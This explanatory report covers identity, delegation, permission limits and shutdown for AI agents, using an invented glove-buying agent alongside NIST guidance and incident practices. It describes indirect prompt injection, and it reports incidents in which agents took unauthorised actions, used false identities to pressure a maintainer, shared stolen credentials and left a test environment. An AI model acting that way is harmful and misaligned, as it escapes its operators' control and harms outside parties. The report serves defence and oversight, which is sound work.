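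The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), an open framework for identifying running software, avoids storing a secret in advance. With SPIRE, the software that implements it, the company first registers a name for the buying agent and features that identify it, such as the user account it runs under and the hash of its program file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. A SPIRE component on each server proves to a central service which machine it is on. When the buying agent starts, it requests a credential from the component on its server. The component gets the requesting program's identity from the operating system and compares the program's features with the registered ones. If they match, the agent receives a certificate with its name, a public key and an expiry time, typically an hour away. The agent proves its name to other systems by signing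 messages with the matching private key.

SPIRE gives the same name to every program that matches a registration. The buying agent's copies in four offices would look identical unless the company registered each one separately. SPIRE also cannot distinguish between helpers that run inside a single program. A company that wants to trace an order to one copy has to plan for this before it issues any credentials.

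### A token that names the person and the agent

The certificate identifies the agent but doesn't show that anyone asked it to buy gloves. To show that, the company can use OAuth. In OAuth, an authorisation server issues tokens, which are signed statements of what the holder may do. An extension called token exchange allows one token to name two parties.

Suppose Dana, a purchasing manager, logs in and asks the agent to restock gloves. The agent sends the authorisation server the token from Dana's login together with its own credential. The server verifies both, checks that Dana may spend the money and that this agent may act for her, and issues a new token for this order. The supplier's ordering system then makes its own checks.

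| Part of the token | Value in this order | What the supplier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorisation server | It accepts this issuer, and the signature is genuine |
| Subject | Dana | She is one of the customer's buyers |
| Actor | The buying agent | The customer lets this agent place orders |
| Audience | The supplier's ordering system | The token is for this system and no other |
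| Permission | Up to 500 boxes of gloves, at most $4,000 | The order is within both limits |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | The token is still valid |
| Key | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | The sender signed the request with the matching private key |

The "actor" entry makes this a case of delegation rather than impersonation. Without it, the supplier's records would show that Dana placed the order herself. The detailed permission uses another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST says was developed because ordinary tokens grant access in coarse, fixed categories. The key entry uses Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), so a thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it without also stealing the private key.

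When the invoice arrives, the company's finance system can match it to the token and to Dana. She answers for this order, but somebody also has to answer for the agent's general conduct, including orders she never saw. In Enterprise Security Tech's report on government guidance for agents, a commentator argues that every agent should have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can access. The operator's register should include the owner's name, because the token won't contain it.

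The example assumes that the supplier has agreed to accept tokens from the company's server. Two firms with a contract can arrange this, but a supplier with 5,000 customers would have to manage 5,000 of these agreements. A draft OAuth extension, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, would let a login service that the supplier already trusts confirm Dana's identity. The supplier's own server would then issue the token.

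### Passing on fewer rights to a helper

The buying agent may start a helper to compare prices. The helper doesn't need permission to order anything, so the agent presents its own token to the authorisation server and asks for a narrower one. The new token lets the helper read offers for two minutes. It still names Dana as the subject, but the helper is now the actor, and the buying agent is listed inside the actor entry as the previous actor. If the helper starts another helper, the chain of actors grows by one.

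The token exchange specification doesn't require the new token to carry fewer rights than the old one, so whether it does depends on the authorisation server's policy. Under the specification, recipients must base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only. A supplier that wanted to refuse any order that had passed through a particular agent would therefore need a rule from outside the specification.

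Limiting what each token permits doesn't limit total spending. If a buying agent with a $4,000 limit gives five helpers permission to order, each with the same limit, no helper has more authority than the agent, but together they can spend $20,000. To prevent this, some system has to keep a running total for the whole task. The IETF's draft on Transaction Tokens addresses part of the problem by carrying the original context through a chain of calls.

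Chains also become harder to read when an agent serves several people. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several principals, meaning the people or organisations whose authority it uses, within one task. If the buying agent combines Dana's order with a colleague's to get a discount, a token with a single subject identifies the wrong person for part of the combined order. The company could issue two tokens, but it would lose the discount. It could instead name the purchasing department as the subject, but the token would then not show which individuals the agent acted for.

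### Who built it, and what is running

A signed provenance record connects a piece of software to its maker. When the vendor's build system finishes a version of the agent, it records the program's hash, the source code version and the build tools, then signs the record. Before installing the program, the company computes the hash again and compares it with the recorded one. If they match and the signature is genuine, the company has the file the vendor built. SLSA, a specification for securing the software supply chain, defines a common format for such records. For an agent, the record would also have to cover the instructions the vendor gives the model, the agent's list of tools and the model itself, since a change to any of these can change what the agent buys.

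The record describes the file when it was built, but someone could alter the program after installation. Hardware attestation addresses this with a security chip. As the server starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before running it and stores the result in the chip. The company's checking service then sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs this number and the stored hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. The service checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip and compares the hashes with the approved list. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old, clean result.

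Attestation doesn't show whether the approved software is any good, and every update requires a new entry on the list. How closely an agent's identity should depend on a machine is also unsettled. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether to tie identities to hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce this. Tying identity strictly to hardware suits a server better than an agent that moves between rented machines every few minutes.

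The company cannot apply these checks to a model that runs on a provider's computers, because it has no file to hash and no chip to query. Suppose the company tests the agent in March and the provider replaces the model in June under the same name. The agent's certificate, tokens and program file stay the same, and every check described so far gives the same result, but the agent may now choose suppliers differently. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for when an agent's capabilities change but its level of trust and authorisation does not, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

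The company can ask the provider for a dated model version that doesn't change, and repeat its tests whenever it moves to a new one. It would still have to trust that the provider is running the agreed version. The provider could let customers check this by running the model on hardware that attests to the model file.

### How valid credentials mislead

People share credentials partly because proper delegation is inconvenient. The Decentralized Identity Foundation gives the example of Bob, who can read Alice's file and wants to let Carol read it too. Under a traditional access list, he has to ask Alice to add Carol, and if Alice is away, he is likely to give Carol his password. Employees share their credentials with agents in the same way, and the logs may then not distinguish the employee's actions from the agent's, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous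 AI* observes. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from a vendor of access-control software, reports that the US National Security Agency wants developers to give each agent its own keys, keep a trusted registry of agents and refuse any agent not in it.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a credential that can be shared is weak evidence of who is using it. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update's account of the independent investigation. A system that checked only whether the credential was genuine would have let them in. Credentials tied to a private key would have been harder to share, although an agent that controls the machine holding the key can still use the key there.

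Self-asserted identity, such as the claims in an agent card or a User-Agent string, is weaker still. An agent may even claim to be a person, which John Fiske, who chairs Kantara's group on identity risk, considers one of the biggest risks. A passkey, a login credential that a device stores in place of a password, doesn't prove that a person is present if the agent can operate the device. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that iProov, which sells face verification, proposes a live face check when an action needs human approval. This would be strong evidence that a person was present, but weaker evidence that they read what they approved.

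An agent with a genuine identity and proper authority can still misuse them on somebody else's behalf. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, had permission to write to a folder that also held billing records. A user who had no access to the folder asked the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system had no way to tell that the compiler was using its own permission to carry out a request from a user who didn't have it.

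AI agents are unusually exposed to this because they read text from strangers and may act on it. Suppose a dishonest shop attempts indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, by sending the buying agent an offer with hidden instructions to buy 500 boxes from the shop at three times the normal price. If Dana's authorisation covers any seller, the agent can obtain a valid token and the shop will receive a properly signed order. If the authorisation names the glove supplier and sets a maximum price, the authorisation server will refuse the agent's request, even if the agent follows the hidden instructions.

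SpruceID, which builds digital identity software, compares agent hijacking to attempts to fool a face scanner, which are covered by the international standard ISO/IEC 30107. Designers of such scanners expect attacks and use several layers of protection, and SpruceID argues that a firm limit on an agent's capabilities should contain the damage when a hijacking succeeds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* claims near-perfect resistance on standard benchmarks for a design in which injected text cannot change the agent's permissions. This is the proposers' own result. No authorisation scheme can prevent a hijacked agent from making a bad choice among permitted actions, such as ordering 500 boxes from an approved supplier when the storeroom is full.

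A verified identity therefore shows whom to contact when an agent behaves badly, but it does not show that the agent behaves well. If the operator has kept the agent's permissions narrow, it also limits the harm the agent can do.

### From research proposals to NIST's ten tenets

Researchers proposed identity schemes for AI agents before NIST took up the subject. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, suggests giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, even a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and co-authors, proposes linking agents to their users by adding agent credentials to OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login protocol built on it. A user could then delegate limited authority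 to an agent, and others could verify that authority. The paper also proposes translating permissions that a user writes in ordinary language into access rules that an auditor can inspect. South's approach is closer to what companies can now deploy because it reuses infrastructure they already have, but Chan's covers information that OAuth tokens don't normally carry.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. It released its concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. In it, Booth and colleagues ask about identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection. Some of their questions are basic, such as which information an agent's identity must include and whether that identity should stay fixed or change with the task. Others are hard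 to answer, such as how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

Besides OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, the paper lists other standards that the project might use, including SCIM, for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems, and Next Generation Access Control, for deciding access based on the attributes of users and resources. The possible demonstrations were agents for office work, security and software development, all running inside an organisation. The first phase excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would have helped the invented company manage its buying agent but would not have helped a supplier that received an order from an agent it had never dealt with.

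The NCCoE received about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme. He also said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of work (Biometric Update reports both remarks). The centre has published a summary of the comments and accepts further ones on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page. FedScoop reports that the centre outlined a first demonstration in September, on agents that help develop and deploy software.

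NIST published ten design tenets on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Harold Booth, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The tenets cover both consumer and enterprise uses, a broader scope than the concept paper's. The table applies Biometric Update's summary of the tenets, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, to the buying agent.

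| What the tenets ask for | What it would mean for the buying agent |
|---|---|
| An accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for | It has its own certificate and never uses Dana's login |
| A link back to whoever launched it | Each token names Dana as well as the agent |
| Minimal access | It can order supplies but cannot read payroll |
| Temporary access | Its permission ends soon after the order |
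| Revocable access | The company can withdraw its permission early |
| Human involvement when the stakes rise | Dana approves unusually large orders |
| Separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try | The model proposes an order, and a separate system applies the spending limit |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | The log of its orders is beyond its reach |

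NIST intends organisations to use the tenets together and to apply them according to risk. To stop a confused deputy, for example, it calls for combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. A deterministic decision gives the same result for the same request, whereas a model might approve a request once and refuse it the next time. The tenets are a guideline, and no laboratory can certify an agent against them until someone writes a test for each one.

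Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The project is meant to close that gap and will produce a practice guide with example systems, architectures and details of how the centre built them.

### What the standards bodies still have to finish

OAuth, token exchange and SPIFFE are usable now, but they don't fully cover requests that cross several systems or companies. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is developing ways for software to carry its identity from one system to another. The OpenID Foundation's Authorization API (AuthZEN) gives applications a common way to check with a separate policy service whether an action is allowed. With it, the company could write the buying agent's spending limit once and have every system apply it. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group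 behind passkeys, is exploring agent credentials bound to a user's identity, though NIST describes this work as early.

A subgroup of the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing in use and deployment. On this view, part of the problem is slow adoption, which new specifications would not solve. Galluzzo says the respondents disagreed over whether agents need an evolution of existing standards or a revolution, with more favouring evolution. Kantara's group had planned to extend its existing risk framework to agents but decided that agents needed a separate one, because they can be copied at scale, have no fixed location and may exist for seconds.

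The case for evolution is strong inside one company, which controls the agent, the authorisation server and most of the systems involved, but weaker between companies. Hushmesh, a security company, argues in a comment under NIST's post that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including those in its key management and administrators, and that these weaknesses add up as agents from different organisations work together. The glove supplier can check a token's signature without knowing how carefully its customer decides who gets one. New cryptography of the kind Hushmesh offers wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the supplier would still have to judge how the customer is run.

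### Objections to agent IDs

The main privacy objection is that a record of what an agent does is often a record of what its user does. If a person's agent presents the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a political party, the three can combine their records. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes pseudonyms that differ from service to service, backed by a credential showing that a real person stands behind the agent. The pharmacy and the bookshop could then not match identifiers, although a shared delivery address would still identify the customer. For a court or a victim to find the responsible person, someone must be able to connect the pseudonym to a name, which makes that party an obvious target for thieves and governments.

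Inside a company, the concern is surveillance of employees. Records that connect each of the agent's actions to Dana also document her working day. The company can keep the link and reduce this risk by restricting who may look up the person behind an action and for what reasons.

Another objection is that a few large providers could come to decide which agents may take part in online trade, because accepting credentials from three of them is less work for a website than assessing hundreds of small ones. An independent developer might then have to buy a credential from a competitor. The best reply is that open specifications such as SPIFFE and OAuth let any organisation issue its own credentials, which trading partners can agree to accept. That works for the glove supplier, which has contracts with its customers. The problem remains on the open web, where there are no such contracts and whoever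 maintains the list of trusted issuers has power over which credentials are accepted, as browser makers do with web certificates.

### Measuring verification

A simple first measure is the share of agents that have their own credential. Suppose 120 of the 150 agents the invented company knows about have one, or 80%. If two independent searches suggest a total of 180 agents, the true share is between 67% and 83%, depending on how many of the 30 missing agents have their own credentials. If a company reports only the share of known agents, it can get a better score by not looking for the rest. The count of 120 may also be too high, because two programs sometimes share a credential that the register assigns to one. The company can look for credentials in use on several machines at once, but this won't detect an employee and an agent sharing a login on one laptop.

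An operator can also measure the share of actions that it can trace to a responsible person. The sample should come from the records of the systems that received the actions, since an agent that leaves no records of its own would otherwise be missed. Suppose an auditor draws 400 actions at random, and for 372 of them the operator's staff can name the agent and the person who authorised it. The traceable share is 93%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 95%. Most actions will be trivial, such as looking up a price, so payments and deletions need a separate sample.

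Staff can also trace an action to the wrong person. If an agent used an employee's login without the employee's knowledge, staff who rely on the log will name the employee, and a careless auditor will count that as a success. To detect such errors, the auditor can arrange some actions whose true author only the auditor knows, and check how often staff identify the author correctly.

An auditor can test whether a system rejects bad credentials by presenting some and counting how many it accepts. Suppose the auditor sends 50 of each of six kinds: tokens with a false signature, expired tokens, tokens meant for another supplier, tokens with an altered spending limit, tokens from an unknown issuer, and genuine tokens copied to a machine without the matching key. A faulty system that never checks the audience entry accepts all 50 tokens meant for another supplier and rejects the other 250. Its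 overall false acceptance rate is 17%, but the separate rates, 100% for that kind and zero for the rest, show where the fault is. If the auditor added 700 more tokens with false signatures, the overall rate would fall to 5% even though the fault remained. A test method therefore has to require a separate result for each kind, as with planted agents.

The number of attempts also matters for faults that appear only occasionally, such as when a server is overloaded. If a system rejects all 300 forgeries of one kind, its true acceptance rate for that kind could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The auditor should also send valid credentials in the same test, because a system that rejects every credential would pass a test made up only of forgeries.

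## Limiting and stopping an agent

The buying agent can have a valid token and still order more gloves than the company has room for. Before the agent acts, the company therefore has to limit what it can do. The company also needs a way to stop the agent when a limit turns out to be too loose.

### Why instructions are not enough

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write a rule in its instructions, such as "never order from a supplier who is not on the list". The model usually complies, but it processes the rule as text alongside offers and emails, so a hijacking attempt in one of them can override the rule.

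An agent can also break a rule when no attacker is involved, because breaking it helps with the task. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs (8%), agents took unauthorised actions in the real world. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for products on sale.

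Even a low failure rate produces many failures when an agent acts quickly. An agent that takes two actions a second takes 172,800 a day. If each action gave the model a chance to break a rule and it complied 99.9% of the time, it would break the rule about 173 times a day. The operator therefore needs limits in separate software, which applies the same rule whatever the model writes.

### Five layers of limits

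| Layer | Example for the buying agent | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | It can use the ordering system but not payroll | Any use of systems outside its job | A bad order within its rights |
| Policy check on each action | A separate program refuses gloves while stock is above 200 boxes | Actions that its account allows but its task does not | Cases that the rule's author did not foresee |
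| Network allowlist | It can reach only its model provider and 12 suppliers | Contact with unknown sites, including sending them data | Harm through an approved address |
| Spending and rate limits | $10,000 a day and 20 orders in any hour | Many small errors in quick succession | Losses below the limit |
| Human approval | Dana approves any order above $2,000 | Serious errors that she recognises | Errors that she overlooks |

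Permissions are often too coarse. An ordering system may offer a single "buyer" role that covers both comparing offers and placing orders, even if an agent only needs to compare them. A policy check can make the finer distinction. The model proposes an order, and the agent's program sends it to a gateway, a separate program that all orders must pass through. The gateway sends the item, price and supplier to a policy service, which checks them against written rules and the day's total so far. The gateway then places the order or returns a refusal. Network rules must block every other path to the supplier, or the agent could bypass the gateway.

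The company also has to decide what happens when the policy service is down. If the gateway refuses every order, which engineers call failing closed, purchasing stops. If it lets orders through, the limit no longer applies, possibly while nobody is watching.

Some vendors sell this kind of check for employees' machines. In *The Most Powerful Actor on the Endpoint Is No Longer Human* (2026), BeyondTrust claims that its product decides, before each action, whether an agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI Codex may delete production code or connect to a given tool. Rules for such agents are harder to write than rules for orders, because a command that deletes old drafts can look just like one that deletes customer records.

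Human approval works only for a small share of actions. BeyondTrust's researchers counted 1.28 million commands that coding agents requested in four weeks in response to about 132,000 prompts, according to Digital Magazin's *KI-Agenten handeln über ihren Auftrag hinaus*. At five seconds per command, checking them all would take nearly 1,800 hours, or 11 people working full time for those four weeks, and they would miss a good deal at that speed. A company should keep approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and a fixed rule should select them, since a hijacked model could describe a serious action as trivial.

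### What has to stop

Suppose the company decides at 10:00 to stop the buying agent and ends its program on the office server. A helper that the agent started on a rented cloud machine keeps running with its own token. An API key for a freight company's booking service still works from any machine that has a copy. A standing order at the supplier still goes out every Monday. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised the same difficulty, saying that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services.

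Fully stopping an agent takes several actions. Revoking its credentials before they expire stops it at every service that checks them, wherever its program runs. Ending its processes stops actions that need no credential, such as deleting local files. Cutting network access can contain programs that the company has not found, but only on networks the company controls. The company also has to search for what the agent left behind. In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder lists new OAuth applications, published software packages, automatic notifications to other systems and notes for other agents.

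Credentials from outside companies are the hardest to withdraw. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust about OpenCode, whose hosted service exposed some users' keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others in October. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the company that issued a key can cancel it, and the account holder who has to request this may not know about the leak.

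Revoking everything at once can disrupt other systems. If the buying agent shares an API key with the stock database, cancelling the key stops both. An operator can stop the agent alone only if it gave the agent its own credentials beforehand. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry site on machine identities, says that revoking too broadly can break critical services, while revoking too narrowly leaves the attacker a way in. Japan AISI's *AI-IRS*, a framework for responding to AI incidents, warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to.

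Even a complete stop does not undo what the agent has already done. The company can cancel an order before it ships and restore a deleted record from a backup, but it cannot recall data the agent sent to a stranger. A delay before serious actions take effect makes more of them reversible. For example, if the supplier holds each order for 15 minutes, the company can cancel any order the agent placed in the last 15 minutes.

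### How much an agent can do before its token expires

Many tokens are self-contained. The supplier's system checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued the token, so the company cannot recall it. Until the token expires, the agent can take at most

$$\text{further actions} = \text{actions per second} \times \text{seconds left on the token}$$

An agent that takes two actions a second can take 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 more actions with a new 60-minute token, and 600 with a new 5-minute token. On average, the decision to stop the agent falls halfway through a token's life, so the expected number of further actions is half the maximum.

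| Token lifetime | Further actions, at most | Further actions, on average | New tokens a day for one agent on one system | Share of tokens that expire during a 10-minute server outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 7,200 | 3,600 | 24 | 17% |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 300 | 288 | 100% |
| 1 minute | 120 | 60 | 1,440 | 100% |

These figures hold only if the authorisation server stops renewing the agent's tokens as soon as the company decides to stop the agent. If nobody disables renewal, the agent keeps its access however short the token lifetime is.

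Short-lived tokens add little traffic. If the company's 180 agents each used four systems, 5-minute tokens would require about 207,000 renewals a day, or 2.4 a second. Dependence on the authorisation server is a bigger problem. A 10-minute outage would interrupt about a sixth of the agents' connections if tokens lasted 60 minutes, and all of them if tokens lasted 5 minutes. Very short-lived tokens also cause false refusals when two machines' clocks disagree.

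A rate limit can restrict an agent more than a shorter token lifetime can. If the gateway allows 20 orders in any hour, the agent can place at most 20 more before a 60-minute token expires, however fast it runs.

### Pushing a revocation signal

The company could avoid the wait by having each supplier check with the company's server before accepting any request. That works at once, but it adds a message to every action and again makes everything depend on one server. With the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, the company's server instead sends a message only when something changes. API Evangelist gives the example of a user who loses their job forty minutes into the life of a one-hour token. OAuth and OpenID Connect alone provide no way to tell the services that accept the token about the change.

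To receive these messages, the supplier's system sets up a stream with the company's server and agrees which events the stream will carry. When the company stops the buying agent, its server creates a signed message that identifies the sender, the recipient, the agent's session and the event. The supplier's system verifies the signature, finds the session and closes it. *Shared Signals Framework* (Tulshibagwale, 2023) specifies two ways to deliver the message. The sender can push it to the recipient immediately, or the recipient can poll, collecting waiting messages at intervals. A supplier that polls every five minutes may react no faster than one that relies on 5-minute tokens.

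*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events such as "session revoked", "credential change" and a change in a user's or device's risk level. It applies to "human or robotic users", so it can cover agents without a new standard. One message can cover every session that matches a combination of user, device and customer. The listed credential types include passwords and certificates but not API keys, which many agents use, although the sender and recipient can agree to add other types.

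Each message can include both the time of the revocation and the time the server issued the message. In one of the specification's examples, the two times are 168 seconds apart, long enough for an agent taking two actions a second to take 336. The numbers are illustrative, but an auditor can calculate the same delay from real messages. The specification defines the message but lets the recipient decide how to respond, so a customer that wants a supplier to close sessions within ten seconds has to put that in the contract.

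The framework and CAEP became final on 2 September 2025, after more than six years of work by tens of companies, according to Tulshibagwale (2025), a co-author of both. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), a draft from July 2026, sets out the minimum features products need to exchange these signals. A final standard may still go unused, as WorkOS's *How to implement OIDC back-channel logout, and why almost nobody has* says of an older OpenID specification for ending sessions, which has been final since 2022. WorkOS sells login software and presents this as its own observation. Until most suppliers accept the signals, the company also needs fairly short-lived tokens, which protect it when a signal gets lost as well.

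### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while an organisation trains or evaluates agents. According to the National Law Review, the practices define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. If the buying agent tried to pay an unapproved supplier and the gateway blocked the payment, the company might record a near-miss.

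An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, while a control incident originates from an AI system. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so an order that results from prompt injection doesn't count. According to the article that Lebanon24 summarises, this distinction is hard to apply during an incident, when investigators know the agent's identity, permissions and actions but seldom its reasons. The operator has to stop the agent in either case and can classify the incident later.

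| Phase | Practices | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Minimal access; single-use machines; a network allowlist behind a monitored gateway; ways to block or end agent activity quickly; drills; a risk assessment before each start |
| Detect | 3–4 | A defined boundary for each agent; monitoring that agents cannot reach; decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary; attacks on the monitors as a test |
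| Respond | 5–6 | Preserved evidence; automatic shutdown of the affected run; a pause for similar agents; revoked credentials and rebuilt environments |
| Recover | 7 | Software restored from verified copies; a check of every control before restart; a replay of the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8–10 | Notice to affected parties and government; public information where appropriate |

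The agencies advise operators to assume, when designing controls, that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also recommend that work start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and that operators have a shutdown policy for both monitor failures and agent misbehavior.

In TechRadar, the Mitiga co-founder mainly criticises the agencies for writing the practices for laboratories. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The practices also leave the identity layer out of the recommended monitoring. Under the practices, a laboratory would revoke only the credentials it controls, so the affected company would have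 to find and cancel the rest.

The criticism is fair, though Mitiga would benefit from more demand for the monitoring he recommends. The agencies say the practices may apply to organisations that deploy agents, and those organisations benefit from the laboratory's duty to notify affected parties. The advice on minimal access and safe restarts works in any company. But some of the guidance makes sense only for a laboratory, such as the recommendation that recovery should not reinforce the unwanted behaviour in further training.

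NIST is planning guidance for other operators. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to revise its general guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. Related guidance would cover autonomous agents. The road map sets no deadlines. Workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, which is a reason to let software trigger the stop and have a person review it afterwards.

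### NIST's control overlays

NIST also plans to adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to agents through control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with extra guidance, that results from tailoring a general baseline. For example, the catalogue already includes least privilege, and an overlay for a single agent could state which permissions to separate, how often to review them and who may extend them. A multi-agent overlay would presumably have to cover the rights that one agent passes to another.

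NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated on 20 October 2026, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among five proposed use cases, but neither overlay exists yet as a public draft. The concept paper dates from August 2025. The only overlay text available is an annotated outline from January 2026, which covers predictive AI (models that forecast or classify). A company that wants to apply the SP 800-53 controls to its buying agent has to tailor them itself.

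### Testing a stop

The cheapest test is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, presented a 60-minute version to the NIST workshop. Saul (2026), who leads incident response for Amazon Web Services' customers, advises companies to list in advance every identity and delegation token that an AI system uses, and to work out what they can isolate without breaking production. A tabletop exercise may reveal that nobody knows who can authorise a stop at the weekend, but the company also needs live drills to find technical faults that discussion cannot reveal, such as a supplier still accepting a cancelled token.

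In a live drill, a test copy of the buying agent runs a harmless price lookup once a second through every route the real agent has, and the company then stops it. The clock starts when someone decides to stop the agent and ends with the last action that any outside system accepts, according to that system's own log. Suppose the decision comes at 10:00:00 and the company revokes the agent's credentials at 10:00:40. The glove supplier refuses the next request, but the freight company receives no signal about the revocation and accepts requests until 10:05:08. The stop took 5 minutes and 8 seconds, although the company would report 40 seconds if it timed only its own part.

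OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Incident Response for Credential Ecosystems* proposes a similar measure, the time until every system that checks credentials honours a revocation. That time depends on how often each system refreshes its stored copy of the revocation data, and on whether it rejects credentials when it cannot get a new copy.

One fast drill is little evidence that other stops will be fast. If the company runs 20 drills, there is a 36% chance that none will be among the slowest 5% of stops. With 59 drills, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops would take no longer than the slowest one it observed. This holds only for stops under conditions similar to those in the drills, so the drills should include nights, busy periods and a failed authorisation server.

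Testers should separately measure the share of routes that the stop closes. If the agent has 12 routes and the stop closes 11, coverage is 92%, but the result is poor if the remaining route leads to the bank. The list of routes should draw on the receiving systems' records, because the company's register may omit the same routes that the stop misses. An auditor can also add a hidden route, such as a spare API key or a scheduled job, and see whether the team finds it. In the same drill, testers should count the other services that the stop broke.

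Finally, the drill must test whether work resumes safely. An agent that restarts in the middle of an order may place it twice or not at all. The auditor can interrupt 50 test orders at different points, restart the agent and check that each order went through exactly once, unless the company knowingly cancelled it. The auditor should also confirm that old tokens still fail and that every limit is back in force, since people sometimes loosen limits to get a service running again.

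### A kill switch at the developer

An operator can stop its own agent, but a developer can stop a model that many operators' agents depend on. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would require the largest developers to have that ability. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from that system. The invented company would be exempt, even if its buying agent used a covered model.

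A bipartisan bill would require covered developers to be able to stop running a model, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a covered incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response and then verify it by audit or inspection. An appeal would not suspend the order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the required capability and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order.

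| | Operator stops its agent | Developer stops the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | One agent, or one organisation's agents | Selected accounts, or everyone who uses the model |
| Undeclared agents | The operator has to find them | They stop if they depend on that developer's servers |
| What may continue | Copies with credentials that the operator doesn't know about | Standing orders, scripts left behind and agents that switch to another model |

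The developer's switch would help most with an agent that its operator cannot find, but it would also stop many agents that had caused no harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of how businesses that depend on a model would keep running. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version. An operator can prepare by rehearsing a day without its model provider.

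TechRepublic notes that lawmakers cited the attack on Hugging Face in support of the bill, but the bill might not have applied to it. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes events during red-teaming or other structured testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The attack arguably wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the exclusion could still apply.

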